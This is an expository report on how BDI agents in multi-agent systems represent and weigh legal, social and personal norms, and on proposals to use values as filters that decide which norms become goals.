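# Values as filters on legal, social and personal norms in BDI agents

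## What BDI agents, norms and values are

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions using an explicit record of its beliefs about the world, its desires (states it has some reason to bring about) and its intentions (what it has committed to doing). Several such programs in one environment form a multi-agent system. Engineers build these systems to run machines and software that must work together. Social scientists build them to study how a population behaves, with each program standing for a person.

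Agents that share an environment need rules, which the field calls norms. A norm states what an agent must, must not or may do in given conditions, and an agent can break it. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, see this flexibility as a large part of the reason for having norms. They give the example of people who went out during a complete COVID lockdown because they felt they needed to see their family. An agent that can break norms needs a way to decide when to do so. One proposal is to use values, which are lasting standards such as health or loyalty. The agent would use its values to choose which norms to adopt as goals and to resolve conflicts between a law, a custom and a rule of its own.

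### The BDI cycle

The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman and his 1987 account of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. As de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan explain in *BDI Agent Architectures*, such reasoning has two steps: deliberation settles which state of affairs to bring about, and means-ends reasoning settles how. The textbook chapter *Practical Reasoning Agents* turns this into a loop, where B stands for beliefs, D for desires, I for intentions and π for a plan:

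```
B := B0;  I := I0
while true do
    get next percept ρ
    B := brf(B, ρ)
    D := options(B, I)
    I := filter(B, D, I)
    π := plan(B, I)
    execute(π)
```

Winikoff and colleagues use the running example of an agent that has to get to work. If the agent perceives that it is eight o'clock and the car is at the garage, the belief revision function, *brf*, removes the old belief that a car is available. Next, *options* generates desires from the current beliefs and intentions, such as being at work by nine and having a long breakfast at home. Desires may conflict at this stage, as these two do. The *filter* function then chooses between them and commits the agent to being at work by nine, which is now a goal.

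The *plan* step looks for a way to reach it. BDI agents usually don't invent plans from scratch. They have a library of stored recipes, each with a context condition that must hold before the agent can use it. The commuting agent has four: walk (if the distance is small), drive (if it has a car), share a ride, or take public transport. With the car gone and the office far away, two remain. Say the agent takes public transport, so that the steps are to go to the station, board the train, wait and get off. The goal together with this plan is an intention, and *execute* carries it out. (Usage varies here. The chapter calls the output of *filter* an intention before any plan exists, and de Silva and colleagues treat "goal" and "desire" as the same thing.)

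In this bare form the agent runs every plan to the end, whatever happens. In the chapter's later versions, the agent executes one action at a time, takes in a new percept after each, and replans if the old plan no longer works. It can also run *options* and *filter* again. Reconsidering takes time, so doing it more often is not always better. The chapter reports experiments in which Kinny and Georgeff compared "bold" agents, which never stopped to reconsider, with "cautious" ones, which did so after every action. Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents tended to do better when it changed fast. The same trade-off affects norms, because a norm can start to apply halfway through a plan, and a bold agent will not reconsider its goal when that happens.

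The standard model includes a step called a filter. *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (Viana, Lucena and Alencar, 2021) lists it among the seven components of the generic architecture. The filter takes beliefs, desires and current intentions, and returns intentions. Current intentions rule out some new goals, since an agent that intends to be at work by nine should not also adopt a goal that would prevent this. Neither norms nor values are inputs. Bratman mentioned what an agent values alongside what it desires, but the loop does not store this separately. The survey by de Silva and colleagues leaves out architectures with further mental attitudes, such as obligations, because these go beyond Bratman's original concept.

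A value filter on norms is therefore an addition to the BDI model, and it fits most naturally before the standard filter. It passes on the applicable norms that the agent's values support, and these then compete with the agent's other desires to become goals. Mc Breen, Di Tosto and colleagues also bring values into the BDI framework in *Linking norms and culture*, but they use values to represent regularities in how people of one culture deal with each other.

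### The parts of a norm

A program can only filter norms that it has in some fixed format. The most common one is ADICO, which Crawford and Ostrom introduced in 1995 in *A Grammar of Institutions*. The letters stand for five parts (the I is the second letter of "aim"). Winikoff and colleagues illustrate them with the norm that a passenger using public transport must have a valid ticket:

| Part | What it specifies | In the ticket norm |
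|---|---|---|
| Attributes | whom the norm addresses | a passenger of public transport |
| Deontic | must, must not or may | must |
| Aim | the action or state at issue | have a valid ticket |
| Condition | when the norm holds | when riding public transport |
| Or else | what follows a violation | pay a fine |

The norm applies to an agent only if the attributes and the condition both fit, so a person who waves a friend off from the platform needs no ticket. The "or else" is usually a second norm. For example, a passenger without a ticket must pay a fine, and he faces a further consequence if he refuses. Winikoff and colleagues point out that this chain ends where someone can force the punishment on the violator.

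Not every norm has all five parts. If nobody has specified when a norm starts to apply, the *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020), which extends the original scheme, treats it as applying "under all conditions". *IG Parser* (2025), a software package for encoding statements in this grammar, requires only the attributes, the aim and the context. The deontic, the "or else" and a sixth part, the object that receives the action, are optional.

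Crawford and Ostrom use "norm" only for a statement that lacks an "or else", and they call the full five-part statement a rule. Watkins and Westphal (2015), in *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements*, repeat Ostrom's example of a norm, that if you use the microwave, you must clean up your own mess. With an enforced fine, it becomes a rule. A statement with neither a "must" nor an "or else", such as "the person who placed the call calls back when the line drops", is only a strategy. Research on agents mostly ignores this division and calls the ticket rule a norm. This seems reasonable, because the distinction between norms and rules is hard to maintain. *The Grammar of Institutions* (2008) argues that, routine behaviour aside, one can always assume some "or else".

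A more useful distinction, which Watkins and Westphal take from Schlüter and Theesfeld, is between types of penalty. Some penalties are automatic, like the risk of a crash when driving on the wrong side of the road. Others are emotional, like guilt or shame, or tangible, like a fine. A single norm can carry more than one type.

Watkins and Westphal also found that people rarely talk about norms in a form that resembles ADICO. In 80 interviews with 76 people who make decisions about restoring oak woodland around Chicago, hardly anyone listed rules. People told anecdotes about how things get done, and the researchers had to reconstruct the norms by hand, sometimes from remarks scattered over several interviews. Any social norm that a modeller writes into an agent in ADICO's five parts is therefore likely to contain a lot of interpretation.

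### Legal, social and personal norms

*Social rules for agent systems* (Mellema, Jensen and Dignum, 2020) gives the fullest comparison of the kinds of norm, distinguishing legal, social and moral norms. Its moral norm is the closest match to what this report calls a personal norm, which an agent holds for itself regardless of what the law or the group requires. *No Smoking Here* (Dechesne and Dignum, 2011) uses the term "private norm" for a norm that agents develop over their lives through their communities and experiences.

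An authority issues and enforces a legal norm. The penalties tend to harm the violator directly, as fines do. The norm exists largely regardless of how many people obey it, and it lapses when the authority abolishes it. Sometimes the authority makes violation impossible, as when a school that forbids parents to park in front of the gate puts up a barrier there. Researchers call this regimentation. A value filter has no effect in such cases because the agent no longer has a choice.

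Social norms exist because the members of a group follow them and expect each other to do the same, so an agent has to believe that the practice exists before it can feel bound by it. The penalty for breaking one is mostly a loss of standing. According to Winikoff and colleagues, a social norm disappears when nobody follows it any more, or when circumstances have changed so much that it hardly ever applies. Mellema and colleagues distinguish social norms from mere conventions with the example of keeping right on a crowded pavement. As a convention, this only stops people from bumping into each other. If someone still keeps right on an empty street, it has probably become a social norm, and people now see it as the good way to walk.

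A personal norm rests on the agent's own values. Society may regard wearing a bicycle helmet as responsible behaviour, while a Dutch person living abroad considers it needlessly cautious. Enforcement is less clear-cut here. Mellema and colleagues say that the community enforces moral norms directly, as it does social ones. This makes sense for morals that many people share, because people judge others by their own moral norms whether or not those others hold them. It can't work for a resolution that only one person has made. Self-enforcement fits that case better. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) use the term in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* for agents enforcing norms on themselves. The penalty would then be guilt, or something like it. The norm lapses when the agent stops seeing the behaviour as good in itself, after which little except habit would keep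 the behaviour going.

One kind of norm can turn into another. A social or moral norm becomes a law, for example, when an authority decides that it is important enough to need active enforcement. This change is the easiest to observe, because someone has to write the law down and announce it. The wording usually becomes more abstract in the process, so that it covers more situations.

A social norm becomes a moral one when people stop thinking "this is good because everyone does it" and start thinking "this is good". Mellema and colleagues cite the old Dutch norm that women did not have paid jobs. It began as a description of normal life, but people later held that staying home with the children was morally better, so the norm came to rest on a value instead of common practice. Mellema and colleagues expect moral norms to become social ones only rarely, because a moral norm seldom prescribes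 a single behaviour that could survive as custom alone.

Laws can also live on as social or moral norms after their abolition. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a Dutch speed limit that rose from 120 to 130 km/h on some highways, while many drivers kept to 120, especially at first. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because driving at 120 is legal under a limit of 130, and those drivers may have done so out of habit or to save fuel, with no norm involved. Mellema and colleagues offer their whole account as a conceptual tool and do not test it against data.

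Field studies of smoking bans suggest how laws and social norms affect each other. *Implementation of smoke-free law in Denpasar Bali* (Suarjana, Astuti and colleagues, 2020) reports that the city adopted a smoke-free law in 2013 but had trouble implementing it, partly because smoking remained so socially acceptable. In the randomized field experiment in *Aspirational Laws in Action*, an unenforced ban made the people it was meant to protect more sensitive to smoking around them, regardless of the material harm and of what they thought of the law. A legal norm whose "or else" is never enforced may therefore still bring disapproval, the typical penalty for breaking a social norm.

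### Values, goals and preferences

The usual account of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes them as beliefs tied to feelings. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the example of people who value independence. They become aroused when something threatens it and despair when they can't protect it. Values also apply across situations. Honesty, for example, is relevant at work, in sport and with strangers. Schwartz (2022) uses this breadth to distinguish values from norms, which usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. People also use values as standards for choosing and judging. They rank values differently, so two people can hold the same values and still act in opposite ways. An agent's ranking or weighting of its values is called its value ordering.

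Schwartz's original 1992 list has ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (care for everyone, and for nature). He arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite values conflict, so an action that promotes stimulation will often demote security.

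Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*. In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) examined answers from 53,472 people and found that the questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 reliably in the vast majority of groups. This is decent support for the longer list, with some weak spots. Health and loyalty, which are often used as examples of values, are narrower than anything on the list of ten and fit most easily under security and benevolence respectively.

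The commuting agent illustrates how values differ from norms, goals and preferences. "Social good" is a value, "passengers must have a valid ticket" is a norm, "be at work by nine" is a goal, and "public transport rather than the car this morning" is a preference. An agent can achieve a goal, and a rational agent drops it once it believes that the state holds, but social good is never completed, however many train rides the agent takes. An agent obeys or breaks a norm, whereas it can only act more or less in line with a value. A preference compares options and depends on both the agent's values and concrete features of each option, such as "slow" or "cheap", which Winikoff and colleagues call valuings.

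The hardest case to tell apart from a value is a maintenance goal, such as keeping a battery charged, because the agent never finishes with that either. But a maintenance goal has a trigger. When the charge drops below 20%, say, the agent adopts a plan to restore it. A value has no such threshold and no plan of its own, which is one reason to treat values as ideals and to let them act through the choice of norms and goals. (Schwartz himself writes that values refer to "desirable goals". He means broad aims of this open-ended sort, and not goals in the BDI sense.)

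### The smoker in the café

Dechesne and Dignum built their simulation around a café after the introduction of a smoking ban, and the same setting gives a compact case of three norms in conflict. A smoker sits in a café with friends who smoke. The law forbids smoking there. His friends light up anyway and expect him to join in. He has resolved not to smoke at all. In ADICO form, with penalties filled in for illustration, the norms are these:

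| | Legal norm | Social norm | Personal norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | anyone in the café | a member of the group | the smoker himself |
| Deontic | must not | must | must not |
| Aim | smoke | smoke along | smoke |
| Condition | inside the café | when the friends are smoking | under all conditions |
| Or else | a fine | teasing, loss of standing | guilt |

His craving for a cigarette is an ordinary desire and doesn't count as a fourth norm. He can do at least four things:

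| Action | Legal norm | Social norm | Personal norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke at the table | broken | kept | broken |
| Stay and not smoke | kept | broken | kept |
| Get the friends to step outside, and smoke with them there | kept | kept | broken |
| Go home | kept | no longer applies, unless the friends take leaving as a refusal | kept |

The law conflicts with the group's norm only in some places, so that conflict disappears on the pavement outside. His own resolution is unconditional, so it still conflicts with the group's norm there. As long as he stays with his friends while they smoke, he can't comply with all three norms. If he goes home, he loses their company, and he avoids the conflict only if they don't object to his leaving.

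## How norms enter a BDI agent when values are left out

The standard BDI loop has no input for norms, so an agent built on it to model the smoker in the café would act on his craving and ignore the law, his friends' expectations and his own resolution. From about 2000, researchers added norms to the loop without adding values. Their designs differ mainly in where a norm takes effect. A norm may create a goal, remove a plan, lower a plan's score or rule out an outcome. Most of the designs resolve conflicts using an order or a set of weights fixed in advance.

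### A norm as an event

*Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (Dignum, Morley and colleagues, 2000) proposes a loop that handles both norms and obligations. A norm here is roughly a social norm, meaning behaviour that benefits the group, with no direct penalty for people who deviate. An obligation has a stated penalty, and the agent owes it to a particular person or organisation. The paper's example is a workplace where people see nine o'clock as the standard time to start. As a norm, this has only indirect consequences, such as someone who always arrives at ten slowly becoming an outsider. It becomes an obligation when the organisation makes it a rule of conduct and, say, docks an hour's pay from anyone who is late more than three times.

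The notation N_x(p | q) means that society x has the norm that p should hold when q holds. Two conditions define it. No state with q but without p may rank above a state with both, and p must hold in all the best states in which q holds. For norms, the ranking depends on how much each state benefits the society, and for obligations, on the punishment the agent would face. Obligations from one source must be consistent, so an agent can't owe Bill both p and not-p, but it can owe p to Bill and not-p to Chris.

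BDI programs usually keep a queue of events, and each plan in the library names the event that triggers it. Dignum and colleagues use this queue to bring norms in:

1. The agent stores its norms much as it stores beliefs, each with its condition.
2. When a condition becomes true, the agent posts a "deontic event" on its own queue. (Deontic means concerned with what one must or may do.)
3. The agent collects the plans that this event triggers and whose context conditions hold.
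4. It deliberates over the options, and only what it selects becomes an intention.

A passenger who boards a train would get an event for the ticket norm, and an obedient passenger would have a plan that responds by buying a ticket. But plans don't have to be obedient, and the paper mentions an unscrupulous agent that responds to a burdensome obligation by leaving the country.

The event therefore only creates a candidate goal, which may not become an intention. The norm may conflict with another norm, as when the weekly seminar clashes with a phone call the agent is obliged to make, or with something the agent already intends. The agent may also never have adopted the norm, or may see that obeying it would make matters worse in this case. The paper covers the conflicts but not the last two cases, where values would help most.

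Dignum and colleagues explain why norms can't simply filter an agent's goals. An agent built that way would obey the norms whenever it could, and they want the agent to decide whether to obey. This objection doesn't apply to a value filter, which works on the norms themselves and can reject one.

An agent could decide whether to meet an obligation by comparing costs, obeying when the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the punishment, exceeds the cost of complying. Dignum and colleagues consider this incomplete, because a decent society also seems to have a norm that people should meet their obligations. They use orderings instead. Suppose an agent, Al, owes one task to his boss Bob and another to his co-worker Chris, and can't do both. The organisation ranks obligations to a boss higher, so a socially responsible Al does Bob's task.

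Another norm requires Al to tell the person waiting for a task if he doesn't intend to do it. This norm concerns his intentions, so it starts to apply only after he has decided, when it may be too late to consider it. The modified loop therefore adds "potential" deontic events before deliberation. Al now has eight options, including doing nothing and telling nobody. He does Bob's task and tells Chris, unless Chris is under severe personal stress and the organisation has a norm against overburdening such people. If no ranking connects that norm with the obligation to Bob, Al may choose either task. The paper attributes the choice to Al's "subjective" preference and treats such preferences as part of an agent's personality. For example, a "legalistic" agent rates all obligations above norms, and a "social conformist" does the opposite.

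### Three orderings and no neutral way to combine them

*From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, the sequel by Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, adds desires and splits the process into two stages. The agent first weighs its desires, obligations and norms against each other and adopts goals. It then forms intentions to reach those goals. Goals, unlike desires, must be feasible and mutually consistent. Each of the three sources gives its own ranking of the possible states of the world, and the difficulty is combining these rankings.

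Their example is a software agent that has to buy a book cheaply and, after some bad luck with timing, has committed itself to three sellers. Its owner can spend $50 at most, so it can pay only one of them:

| Seller | Price | If the agent doesn't pay | Ranked first by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | a $10 cancellation fee | obligations, because the penalty is the most severe |
| eBay | $35 | damage to its public reputation | norms, because public commitments take priority |
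| El Cheapo, a book broker | $28 | some hassle, and a loss of reputation with the broker only | desires, because $28 plus Amazon's fee is still the lowest total |

Dignum and colleagues would like a general rule for such cases, but a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits what any such rule can achieve. It seems obvious that a good combined ranking should depend only on the separate rankings, agree with any strict preference that none of them contests, and compare any two options that at least one of them compares. No single ranking should always dictate the result. Arrow showed that no method of combining rankings has all of these properties in general. Doyle and Wellman later showed that the problem also arises when the rankings belong to one agent.

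The usual solution is to allow a dictator, meaning one source that always takes priority. An agent is "dutiful" if that source is its obligations, "social" if it is norms, and "hedonistic" if it is desires. In the book example, the dutiful agent would pay Amazon, the social agent eBay, and the hedonistic agent El Cheapo.

Another approach converts everything to one numerical scale, so that a very strong desire can outweigh a small penalty. But the weights are the same in every situation, even though a gain of $10 matters less to someone whose income has risen. Dignum and colleagues also propose a majority rule, under which the agent picks whatever at least two of the three sources favor. This fails for the book, where each source favors a different seller. The agent could then fall back on a fixed order, but Dignum and colleagues concede that such an order "will not distinguish between the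 consequences of different situations".

The last proposal is to work out the state each choice leads to and compare the states' scores. This seems the most promising, but the paper doesn't say where the scores come from. In the story, the agent avoids having to resolve the conflict. Amazon waives the fee, the eBay seller turns out to have misdescribed the book, and the agent buys from El Cheapo.

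### BOID

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives agents separate components for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, the four terms behind the acronym. It classifies agents as types such as "realistic" or "social" by how they resolve conflicts between these components. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) uses the same principle.

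*BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, by Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, describes reasoning in which every component is a set of if-then rules. The agent starts from facts, applies a rule whose conditions they satisfy, adds the conclusion to the facts and repeats this until nothing new follows. A planner then works out how to achieve the result. When two rules have contradictory conclusions, the one with the higher priority wins.

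The smoker makes a small example, reduced for now to the law, his craving, and an earlier intention to order a coffee whenever he isn't smoking:

```
Facts:  in_cafe, friends_smoke
B:      friends_smoke      ->  offered_cigarette
O:      in_cafe            ->  not smoke
I:      not smoke          ->  order_coffee
D:      offered_cigarette  ->  smoke
```

At each step the agent applies the highest-ranked rule that adds something new without contradicting what it has already derived. Two orders give opposite goals:

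| Step | Social agent: B, O, I, D | Selfish agent: B, D, I, O |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B adds *offered_cigarette* | B adds *offered_cigarette* |
| 2 | O adds *not smoke* | D adds *smoke* |
| 3 | I adds *order_coffee* | I doesn't apply, and *smoke* blocks O |
| 4 | *not smoke* blocks D | |
| Result | don't smoke, order a coffee | smoke |

Both agents have the same facts and rules. The order of the components also affects later steps, since the selfish agent never gets to the coffee. Four components allow 24 strict orders. If beliefs always come first, which prevents wishful thinking, six remain.

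The example becomes harder with the friends' norm added, as the rule *friends_smoke → smoke*. It belongs in O, next to the law, and an order over components doesn't settle a conflict inside one component. The designer can give each rule its own priority, but then has to decide by hand which of the two should win. The smoker's resolution raises a different problem. As an obligation to himself it would belong in O with the other norms, and as a standing intention it would belong in I, where it might rank above or below all of them. The four letters don't distinguish legal, social and personal norms. (Dechesne and Dignum's smoking-ban model does rank these kinds against each other.)

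BOID has had more influence as an idea than as software. Meneguzzi and colleagues find it elegant but say that few practical systems use it. They attribute this to a lack of robust implementations, the heavy computation that richer languages require, and the difficulty of foreseeing how a large set of rules will interact.

### Where the norm acts in later designs

Later designs place the norm at different points of the BDI cycle:

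| Design | What the norm changes | Can the agent violate a norm it has adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| NoA | the available actions | no, but a later version allows it |
| Normative AgentSpeak(L) | the plan library | no, as long as the changes to the library stand |
| ν-BDI | the ranking of plans | yes, if the plan still scores highest |
| n-BDI | the desires | yes, if its willingness to comply is too low |

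NoA (Normative Architecture) is the strictest. According to Yan and colleagues, its agents exclude any action that would violate a norm they have adopted. This is regimentation built into the agent instead of imposed from outside. An extension of NoA only marks such actions, and the agent can decide later whether to perform them.

Meneguzzi and Luck's Normative AgentSpeak(L) extends a common programming language for BDI agents. The agent perceives a new norm as it perceives anything else, and may ignore it. If it accepts a prohibition, it suppresses the plans that would violate it. If it accepts an obligation, it adds a plan to fulfil it. These changes depend on the norm's activation and expiration conditions. Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method is coarse, because a norm can cover only one very specific instance of a plan or all instances. In both NoA and Normative AgentSpeak(L),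 the agent's real choice is whether to adopt the norm, and it makes that choice before any of these mechanisms apply.

#### Ranking plans by violations

Meneguzzi and colleagues designed ν-BDI (the Greek letter is a pun on "new") so that agents can break norms when they have to. Before it commits to a plan, the agent simulates the plan step by step and counts the norms that it would fulfil and violate. Each plan then gets a score:

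```
utility = base utility + (fulfilments × fulfilment weight) − (violations × violation weight)
```

Base utility is what the plan is worth for the agent's goals. The paper's example is a flood in area 1. The agent's plan is to seal off the area, evacuate the people to area Y and send emergency services from area Z. Sealing off area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area, and another requires the emergency services to come from areas 2 to 4. With both weights at 1 and no base utility, the six options score as follows:

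| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on unsafe areas | Duty to send from nearby | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | fulfilled | fulfilled | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | fulfilled | violated | 0 |

The agent picks the fourth option, as it should. If that option weren't available, four others would tie at 0. Two of them send people into danger, while the other two only bring help from further away. Most people would not consider these equally good, but the formula gives them the same score because it counts violations and weights them all equally. Separate weights for each norm would break the tie, but the designer would need some reason for choosing them.

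Meneguzzi and colleagues provide a way to detect conflicts between norms, but say that resolving those conflicts is outside the scope of their paper.

#### Turning a norm into a desire with a strength

The similarly named n-BDI, which Criado, Argente and colleagues describe in *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, is a separate design. It builds on agents whose beliefs, desires and intentions have degrees between 0 and 1. In their example, a fireman is looking for victims in a burning building, and a norm requires him to abort the rescue if it becomes too risky.

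Three experts rate the importance of this norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The agent averages these ratings, giving less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, and gets 0.64. It then computes how relevant the norm is now, how willing it is to comply, and how strong the resulting desire should be:

```
relevance   = importance × belief that it is risky × belief that he is a fireman
            = 0.64 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.32

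obeying     = average desirability of the consequences of obeying
            = (0.5×1 + 1×0)/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33

violating   = average desirability of the consequences of violating
            = (0.25×1 + 1×0)/(0.25 + 1) = 0.20

willingness = obeying − violating = 0.13

strength    = relevance × willingness = 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04
```

The averages weight each consequence by its probability. Aborting has a desirability of 0 in itself, but gives the fireman a 50% chance of survival. Continuing gives him a 25% chance of saving another victim. He values both lives at 1. His willingness of 0.13 exceeds the example's threshold of 0.05, so the norm becomes a desire to abort, with a strength of 0.04. This is much lower than the 1 he attaches to the victims' lives, but in the example it is enough to make him drop his intention to continue and leave the building.

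In n-BDI, the norm competes with the agent's other desires, and the agent obeys or violates it because of the consequences it expects. Those expectations are closer to a reason for the choice than anything in BOID.

Criado and colleagues tested the design in simulated fires on grids of 3 to 10 squares a side, with 1,000 runs for each combination of grid size, door size and number of victims. They compared a fireman who knew no norms, one who always left when the risk passed a fixed threshold, and three n-BDI firemen. The "empathetic" one valued his own life and the victims' equally, the "coward" valued theirs at half his own, and the "brave" one did the reverse. They measured victim survival relative to the average number that the fireman without norms could rescue, and calculated success by multiplying the fireman's survival rate by the victims'.

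| Fireman | Victims' survival | Fireman's survival | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed risk threshold | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
| Empathetic n-BDI | 87.83% | 76.8% | 66.76% |
| Coward n-BDI | 84.22% | 79.8% | 66.17% |
| Brave n-BDI | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

The best n-BDI fireman beats the fixed threshold by a modest 3.6 percentage points. The n-BDI firemen differ much more from each other. The brave one scores 30 points less than the empathetic one, although they all reason about the norm in the same way. Most of the result therefore depends on two numbers that the experimenters set by hand, the desirability of the fireman's survival and that of the victims' survival. These numbers already look a lot like values, and a later extension of n-BDI adds values explicitly.

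### Norms as a filter on outcomes

Norms can also act on a list of things that the agent already wants. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive desires, goals and intentions from such a list, which they write as an "outcome rule". Alice's rule for Saturdays is:

```
saturday  =>  visit John  ⊙  visit parents  ⊙  watch a movie
```

The symbol ⊙ means "or, failing that". All three outcomes are desires, meaning that Alice finds them acceptable, and her goal is the one she likes best. Her intention is the best outcome that her beliefs don't rule out. If John is away, she intends to visit her parents. Her "social intention" is the best outcome that neither her beliefs nor the norms rule out. Suppose John is serving a sentence at home and the law forbids visits during the first two months. In the third week, Alice could visit him, but as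 a social agent she visits her parents instead.

Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute all this in time proportional to the size of the rule set, which makes the approach practical for large sets of norms. But the approach uses norms to filter the agent's wishes, whereas a value filter selects among the norms themselves. A social agent, as they define it, never knowingly commits to anything that violates a norm, so it never considers whether a norm deserves to be obeyed. It is also unclear what such an agent could do in the café, where the law forbids smoking at the table and the friends' norm forbids abstaining.

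### Legal rules for conflicts between norms

Three traditional legal rules cover most conflicts between norms. A norm from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority (*lex superior*), so a statute overrides a city by-law. A later norm overrides an earlier one (*lex posterior*). A more specific norm overrides a more general one (*lex specialis*), so a clause that permits smoking in separate, ventilated rooms is an exception to a general smoking ban.

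A program can apply these rules if it stores the issuer, date and scope of every norm. It also needs a ranking of the rules, because they can conflict. If a general law is newer than a specific one, *lex posterior* gives priority to the general law and *lex specialis* to the specific one. Courts often, but not always, apply the specific law in such cases.

Each rule presupposes that the conflicting norms belong to one legal system, which is why none of them works for the smoker:

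- **Higher authority.** A parliament ranks above a city council because the same constitution gives both of them their powers. The smoker's friends have no place in that hierarchy, and neither does he as the author of his own resolution.
- **Later norm.** A new statute replaces an old one because the same legislature can change its mind. The friends' custom has no date of enactment. The smoker's resolution may have one, but making it after the ban took effect doesn't repeal the ban, and a new ban wouldn't cancel his resolution.
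- **More specific norm.** "Smoke along when your friends are smoking" covers fewer situations than "nobody may smoke in a café". This doesn't make it an exception to the law, because the people who made the law never meant to leave room for it.

Ranking law above custom does not settle what the smoker should do. Some legal systems recognise custom as a source of law and place it below statute, but a custom with that status has become a legal norm. For other customs, the ranking settles only what is legally valid, and the smoker already knows that smoking at the table is illegal. Dignum and colleagues similarly argue that if Al owed something to Chris as a relative instead of as a colleague, there might be no objective way to compare this with his obligation to Bob.

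### What a fixed order leaves out

A fixed order gives an answer wherever it applies, but it doesn't contain a reason for that answer. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, Alice has one rule for visiting John on Saturdays (*r2*) and another for staying away when he is ill (*r4*). John is ill, but she hasn't seen him for a long time and has recently visited her parents, so she lets the Saturday rule win. The logic records only *r2 > r4*, and her reason is left to the paper's explanation. If Alice were a program, *r2* would still win the following Saturday, when she had just seen John and the reason no longer held.

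Reasons also matter when two agents rank their norms in the same order. Suppose two smokers both rank the law above custom, one because he fears the fine and the other because he cares about the health of the staff. They behave identically until the city stops enforcing the smoking ban. After that, the first has no reason to keep abstaining, while the second has as much reason as before. An agent that stores only "law above custom" can't represent this difference.

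Researchers working on BOID seem to have felt a similar need. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) present an extension as part of a project to make explicit the reasoning behind adopting and prioritising goals.

Fixed orders take little computation, and an engineer can check in advance what the agent will do, which may be all that a factory controller needs. An agent with values still has to rank them, for example health against loyalty, and that ranking needs a justification too. But a ranking of values covers more norms than a ranking of the norms themselves. The smoker could apply the same ranking of values to the ban, to his friends' expectations and to a norm he meets for the first time tomorrow, whereas an order over individual norms would need a new entry for each.

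## Values as ideals that decide which norms become goals

A value here is an ideal, such as health, by which the agent judges states, actions and norms. For the smoker, going home is healthier than sitting in the smoke, and a smoking ban does more for health than a custom of joining in when others smoke. The agent can't plan for health itself, because the *plan* step of the BDI loop needs a state to reach and a value is never completed.

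The ticket norm, by contrast, specifies exactly what a passenger must have and when, but none of its five parts gives a reason why this is good. The fine is only a reason not to get caught. The Embassy of Good Science's *Values and norms*, a page on research ethics, describes a value as "an overall ideal" and a norm as a specification of what people have to do or omit, which the underlying value justifies. An agent that knows its own values could check whether they justify each norm it meets. If they do, the norm may become a goal. Otherwise the agent still knows that the norm exists and that breaking it may cost money, but it doesn't adopt compliance as a goal.

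### From cut-off evaluations to filters

The account of what a value is in someone's mind comes from a cognitive science paper, Miceli and Castelfranchi's *A cognitive approach to values* (1989), which starts from evaluations. An evaluation is a belief that something has the power to achieve a certain goal, as when a cook thinks a knife is good for cutting bread. A value is a "cut off" evaluation, in which the information about the goal is missing. People who call altruism a value mean that it is good without saying what it is good for, and they may not know.

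Miceli and Castelfranchi use this definition to explain why values are unfalsifiable, indefinite and normative. Their reasoning seems to be that we can test a knife by cutting bread with it, but we can't test altruism this way because nobody has named a purpose it could fail at. Also, "good for cutting bread" matters only to someone who wants to cut bread, while plain "good" seems to apply to everyone, much as a command does. In *The role of evaluation in cognition and social interaction* (2000), they added "terminal" to the list, presumably because a chain of reasons stops when it reaches a value.

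On this account, a value is a kind of belief, general enough to apply to norms as well as to objects such as knives. But a program can't do much with only the belief that health is good, so someone also has to tell it which things are healthier than others.

Mc Breen and colleagues, who work within the BDI framework, describe a culture as a system of shared values and represent it by "metanorms", which define appropriate behaviour in different relationships. In their model, culture affects whether people accept a policy that introduces a new norm, such as a smoking ban. *Simulating the Emergent Impact of Regulations Across cultures*, the progress report of SEMIRA, the project that produced this work, calls metanorms "relationally operationalized values". Each has a pre-condition about the relationship and a post-condition that prescribes an intention. Metanorms stay constant throughout a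 simulation, while social norms can emerge within days or months. The model comes close to having values determine which norms people adopt, but the values act through a whole culture, and because metanorms prescribe intentions, the individual agent has little to decide.

The SEMIRA project compared smoking bans in Italy, Portugal and the Netherlands. Before the bans, support for banning smoking in bars was highest in Italy and lowest in the Netherlands. In a 2009 survey, 13% of Italian, 39% of Portuguese and 87% of Dutch respondents reported seeing people smoke inside a bar. SEMIRA concludes that support before a ban strongly predicts how much people smoke in bars afterwards. This fits the idea that people take up a law when it agrees with what they already care about. However, the comparison covers only three countries, support for a ban is not itself a value, and Portugal and the Netherlands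 still had smoking bars alongside non-smoking ones.

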